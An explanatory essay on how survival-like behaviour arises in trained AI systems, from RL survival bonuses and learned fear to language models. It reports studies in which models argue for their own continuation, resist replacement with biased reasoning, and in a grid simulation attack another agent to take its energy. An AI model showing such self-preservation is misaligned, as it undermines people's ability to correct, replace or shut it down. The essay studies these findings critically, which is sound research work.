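Engineers usually train a reinforcement learner in episodes, or attempts at a task. In Cart-Pole, a classic test, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. It gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen, and the episode ends when either condition fails. The training program then adjusts the learner and starts another episode. A single learner can therefore improve over thousands of failures, whereas a population of gazelles becomes warier only over generations.

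But the network that dropped the pole survives the end of the episode and controls the cart in the next attempt. Training can teach it to keep the pole up, but it can't learn from its own deletion, just as a gazelle can't learn from being killed. Developers do discard systems that work badly and build on those that work well. This resembles selection, but it favours whatever the developers want, which may include a readiness to be replaced.

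A system also learns to avoid an ending only if the ending reduces its reward. Martin and colleagues proved that their ideal agent would seek death if all its other rewards were negative, and programmers have produced the same effect by accident. This can happen in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such programs, notes that many of them wrongly assign a value of 0 to the end of an episode.

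One of its tests has only three states. The agent can go back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. In one version every step earns 1, so the agent should keep going. In the other every step earns −1, so it should end the episode at once. A program with a hidden bias towards continuing will do well on the first version and badly on the second.

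The formula for the reward can create this bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) discusses the reward log *D*, where *D* is a score between 0 and 1 for how much an action looks like the expert's. Because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, even good imitation earns a penalty. An agent that scores 0.9 on each of 100 steps collects about −10.5, while one that ends the episode after a single such step collects about −0.1. Rewards that are always positive can instead lead an agent to put off finishing a task. One remedy is to learn a separate reward for the final state.

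Training in episodes doesn't always make a system avoid endings. When developers train a language model to solve mathematics problems, for example, an episode typically ends with the model's answer. The reward depends on whether that answer is right, so the model loses no reward by finishing.

### Rewards for staying upright

Even when falling over loses a robot a lot of future reward, a beginner may be slow to discover this. Engineers often help by adding a reward for survival. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard test task, asks a simulated human figure to walk forward as fast as it can without falling. At each step it receives

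5 + 1.25 × (forward speed) − (small penalties for effort and hard contact)

The 5 is a "healthy" bonus, which the figure gets as long as its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. If the torso leaves this range, the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds each.

Ignoring the penalties, a figure that throws itself forward at 3 metres per second and hits the ground after 50 steps earns 187.5 without the bonus, while one that stands still earns nothing. With the bonus, the dive earns 437.5 and standing still earns 5,000. Walking at 1 metre per second for the whole episode earns 1,250 even without the bonus, so a figure that can walk well already gains by staying up. The bonus mainly helps a learner that can't walk yet, just as a penalty for thirst helped Singh's agents before they had learned that they needed water.

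A survival bonus can also make a learner too cautious. If the figure runs at 2 metres per second and falls halfway through the episode, it earns 3,750 with the bonus, less than it would earn by standing still. Without the bonus, the run earns 1,250 and standing still earns 0.

Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a one-legged figure, gets a bonus of 1 for each step it stays upright. The episode ends if its height falls to 0.7 metres or its torso tilts by about 11 degrees. Staying upright can supply at most 1,000 of the task's target score of 3,800, so the figure has to hop to reach the target.

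Earlier versions of both tasks had a bug that gave the bonus even on steps when the figure was unhealthy. This made little difference while a fall ended the episode, because the fall still stopped the bonus. But users can switch that rule off, and then every figure would have received the same total bonus whatever it did, so the bonus would not have trained it to stay up.

These tasks are simple by current standards, but engineers still use survival rewards to train humanoid robots. In *Echo in the Steps* (2026), a robot learning parkour gets a reward of 3 for being "alive" at each time step and at most 2 for moving at its commanded speed. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a survival reward of 1. *CLOT* (2026), which trains robots to copy a human operator's movements, combines a survival bonus of 0.2 with a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early.

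The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the robots' other rewards differ. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a walking robot gets 0.05 for being alive, but up to 1.8 for being upright and up to 1 for keeping its body at the right height. A separate safety reward also depends on its height, tilt and balance. Evolution seems to have done something similar by making animals averse to the things that usually come before death.

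All of these rewards are for staying upright rather than for staying switched on, and the robot normally receives them only during training. Once deployed, it keeps its balance because training has shaped its network to do so, which is closer to a reflex than to a terminal desire to survive.

### A fear that the learner cannot forget

Training can also undo what a system has learned about danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring, often by training on a store of recent experiences. Once a network has learned to avoid an accident, new experiences gradually replace the records of old accidents in the store. The network then forgets those accidents and may repeat the mistake. A very large penalty doesn't prevent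 this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

Their simplest example is a player on a hill, whose position runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each step moves the player about 0.01 up or down and earns a reward equal to its position. If the player goes past 1, it falls off and the episode ends. The network quickly learned to turn back before the edge, but with more training it eventually always moved towards it.

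Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability *F* that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. They subtracted λ*F* from the value of entering each situation, where λ sets the strength of the fear. Half of the fear model's training examples come from a separate store of the moments that led up to past catastrophes, so later training doesn't erase what it learned from them.

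On the hill, with λ set to 40, every learner with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a fear that began five steps before a catastrophe sometimes came too late to save the pole, and starting it 20 steps before worked better. Fear also improved scores in three Atari games. The fearful player lost fewer lives than the ordinary one in *Asteroids*, but lost them about as often in *Seaquest*. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary network never scored in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned quickly.

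Fear can also reduce an agent's reward. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best behaviour spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the situations the agent fears, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step when λ is 0.5, but could reach 0.4 when λ is 40. A very strong fear is therefore safe to add only if a good agent would almost never need to go near the danger, as with Rayo and Robson's polar bears.

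The agent learns this fear from its own catastrophes, after a person has specified which events count as catastrophes, so the fear is not innate. A robot that could not survive its first accident would need another source of information.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to give an AI agent a built-in aversion to deadly dangers. Their agent moves through a simulated street scene in which rewards are rare and death ends the episode without a penalty. A "parent" supplies a few examples of dangerous behaviour, each a short series of images. A memory network compares these examples with the agent's latest views and punishes the agent when the two are similar. The agent learned to avoid fatal situations without first experiencing them. Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes from other monkeys in much the same way, and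 both methods depend on a teacher that already recognises the danger.

### Goals that are quick to compute

Training might also produce a desire to survive that nobody put into the reward function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers systems that learn to search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. Training selects such a system for its performance, so it could end up with any goal that led to good performance during training.

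Some goals take much less computation to pursue than others. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should not stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution saved children this work by making them dislike pain in itself. Similarly, training might give a system goals that usually lead to reward. The system could then spend its computing time planning how to achieve those goals, and would avoid the mistakes it might make in deriving them.

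Hubinger and colleagues expect this to happen more in complicated environments and when training penalises slow computation. Gradual training could also make it more likely, because a system can benefit from pursuing a simple goal before it understands how that goal serves its designer's purpose. The simple goal may therefore develop first.

They also ask when training would produce a system that searches for solutions at all, rather than one with a ready response to everything. In their simplified model, the total problem-solving effort that goes into each situation is

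(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

*P* is the effort available in training, *N* is the number of situations that need different solutions, *x* is the effort the system itself applies in each situation, and *f*(*x*) is the training effort needed to give it that ability. Suppose *P* is 1,000, *x* is 10 and *f*(*x*) is 500. With 10 situations, ready responses get 100 units each, while a system that searches for solutions gets 60 per situation, 50 from the remaining training effort and 10 from its own. With 100 situations, ready responses get 10 units each and the searching system gets 15. Systems that work out solutions therefore have the advantage when situations vary widely, even though the need to be quick favours giving them simple goals.

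Hubinger and colleagues did not apply their argument to survival in machines. It would apply most clearly if a system's actions affected whether it stayed on, and staying on reliably led to reward. A coffee robot trained in a kitchen with a working off switch might meet both conditions, and its behaviour in training might not show whether it wanted to keep running or only to deliver coffee. But a trainer could include episodes in which the robot earns more reward by letting someone switch it off. A language model that only answers questions in training can't affect whether it stays on, so this argument gives no reason to expect it to value staying on.

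The argument also depends on how much computation the simpler goal would save. The child has to reason about the next twenty years, but the robot only has to infer that it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Many language models can now work through long chains of reasoning before they act, so they could make this inference in a sentence and store the conclusion. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to expect such a model to value survival for its own sake, though it may be a good reason to expect simple goals whose usefulness is harder to work out.

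A robot that has started to tip over, by contrast, has no time to reason about why falling is bad. The simulated humanoid has to choose a new set of movements every 15 milliseconds. The case for a built-in response is therefore as strong here as it is for a fish. But a robot could use a fast system for balance and slower reasoning for everything else, and the fast system would not need to represent death or shutdown.

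### What language models learn from text

Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so to make people care about spreading their genes, evolution would have had to build in an understanding of genes as well. Evolution also had to specify the whole brain through DNA, while neural network training adjusts each connection directly.

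A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, so it can know which mushrooms are deadly and how developers train, copy and delete models. For any danger that people have described accurately, it needs built-in preferences much less than Rayo and Robson's individual did. It may still not know about dangers that nobody has written about, such as new ways for a new kind of machine to fail.

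The same text is full of people who are afraid to die. They plead for their lives in novels and describe their terror in memoirs. To predict the next words in such writing, a model has to learn when people are afraid and what they do about it.

Turner argued that genes could not directly create a fear of death, because they would have to locate the idea of death in a brain that had not yet formed it. Training on text avoids this problem because writers describe death and the dread of it together, so a model can learn the connection from examples. This abstract fear could be one of the easiest for a language model to pick up, even though it may have been the hardest for evolution to build.

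A model can predict a frightened person's words without wanting anything itself. But if people use it as an agent, its text can determine its actions. A model that played the part of someone afraid to die could resist being switched off, whether or not it wanted to live.

Such a fear might also be poorly suited to the model's circumstances. Selection adjusted the gazelle's fear of lions to the danger lions posed, but nothing comparable adjusted human writing about death to suit a language model, which developers can pause, copy and restore. A model that imitated human fear might object to the end of a conversation, which deletes nothing, and ignore the deletion of its last copy.

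*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that text can teach a model to argue for its own continuation. The researchers trained some models on answers in which an AI explained, in the first person, why its continued operation mattered. They trained others on answers without this personal stake that kept practical arguments for continuing, such as the disruption a shutdown would cause. In 36 new situations, the models trained on the first-person reasons showed the strongest self-preservation. One, acting as a university help-desk assistant during a change of systems, argued clearly for being kept but did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone. The researchers chose the texts to produce this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it ordinary writing produces.

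### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents controlled by language models on a 30-by-30 grid. The agents used up energy as they moved, gained more by reaching energy sources, and died if they ran out. Their instructions included these rules but no directive to stay alive.

In one experiment, an agent had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in every trial. When the path led through poison, which the instructions said would soon kill them, they crossed it in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it every time.

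Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival before their task. But the models that always went ahead got only about 7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure could have foreseen this and decided not to set off. Separating the two motives would require poison that kills an agent just after it collects the treasure. Then only an agent that cared more about surviving than about its task would stay.

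In another experiment, the agents had no task. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the environment contained no more. Either agent could kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy.

The desire to finish an assigned task can't explain these attacks. But when the researchers added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct, since death in a game doesn't matter. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was playing a character and the new sentence changed that character. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the added sentence as without it. The percentages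 are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per model in each condition, so one or two trials could change them a lot.

In a separate run with plenty of energy, agents controlled by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Each birth used 150 units of energy, so reproducing did not help the parent survive. We would expect this if the models were imitating living things, which feature heavily in their training text. Masumori and Ikegami also think the behaviour comes from human writing, but they did not compare models trained on different texts.

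### Judging one's own replacement

Researchers have also tested whether models resist shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds weak evidence of self-preservation in two of these studies, but no way yet to tell whether an instrumental motive or the scenario itself produced the behaviour.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test with no unfinished task. They told a model that it was in use at a company, gave it test scores for itself and a newer model, and asked whether the newer model should replace it. They then gave it the same scores but told it that it was the newer model. The newer model always scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points. Either answer could be reasonable, since changing systems takes time and money, but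 the answer should not depend on which role the model has. The researchers counted how often a model said "keep the old one" as the old model and "switch" as the new one.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though developers have since released stronger models. The bias was greatest when the newer model was only slightly better. When playing the old model, the models often raised risks of switching that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed the same risks when playing the new one.

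This might be self-preservation, or the models might be arguing for whichever side they were given. A person asked to speak for an old printer, and then for its replacement, might be just as inconsistent without caring about either. When the models judged as outsiders, they agreed with the new model's side more than the old one's, but that doesn't settle the question because the new model had better scores and so an easier case.

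The rate for one version of Qwen3-30B fell from 77% to 32% when it was told to accept replacement, and to 68% when the new model was instead described as a fine-tuned version of the old one. The smaller drop could mean that a model is less averse to replacement if part of it continues, although a modified version of the same system is also likely to cause less disruption.

A low rate doesn't always show good judgement. In another test that used real models' names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in more than half of the trials against nearly every rival, including some with lower scores than its own.

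Reasoning for longer made the models more consistent:

| Model | Rate with little or no reasoning | Rate with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |

The models' bias towards themselves declined with more reasoning, which fits better with a quick response learned from text than with a reasoned conclusion that survival was useful. More reasoning might have strengthened a bias based on such a conclusion, but it could partly correct a learned response by making the models compare the scores carefully. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated, the rate for the version that reasons at length fell from 33% to 20%, while the rate for the other version hardly changed.
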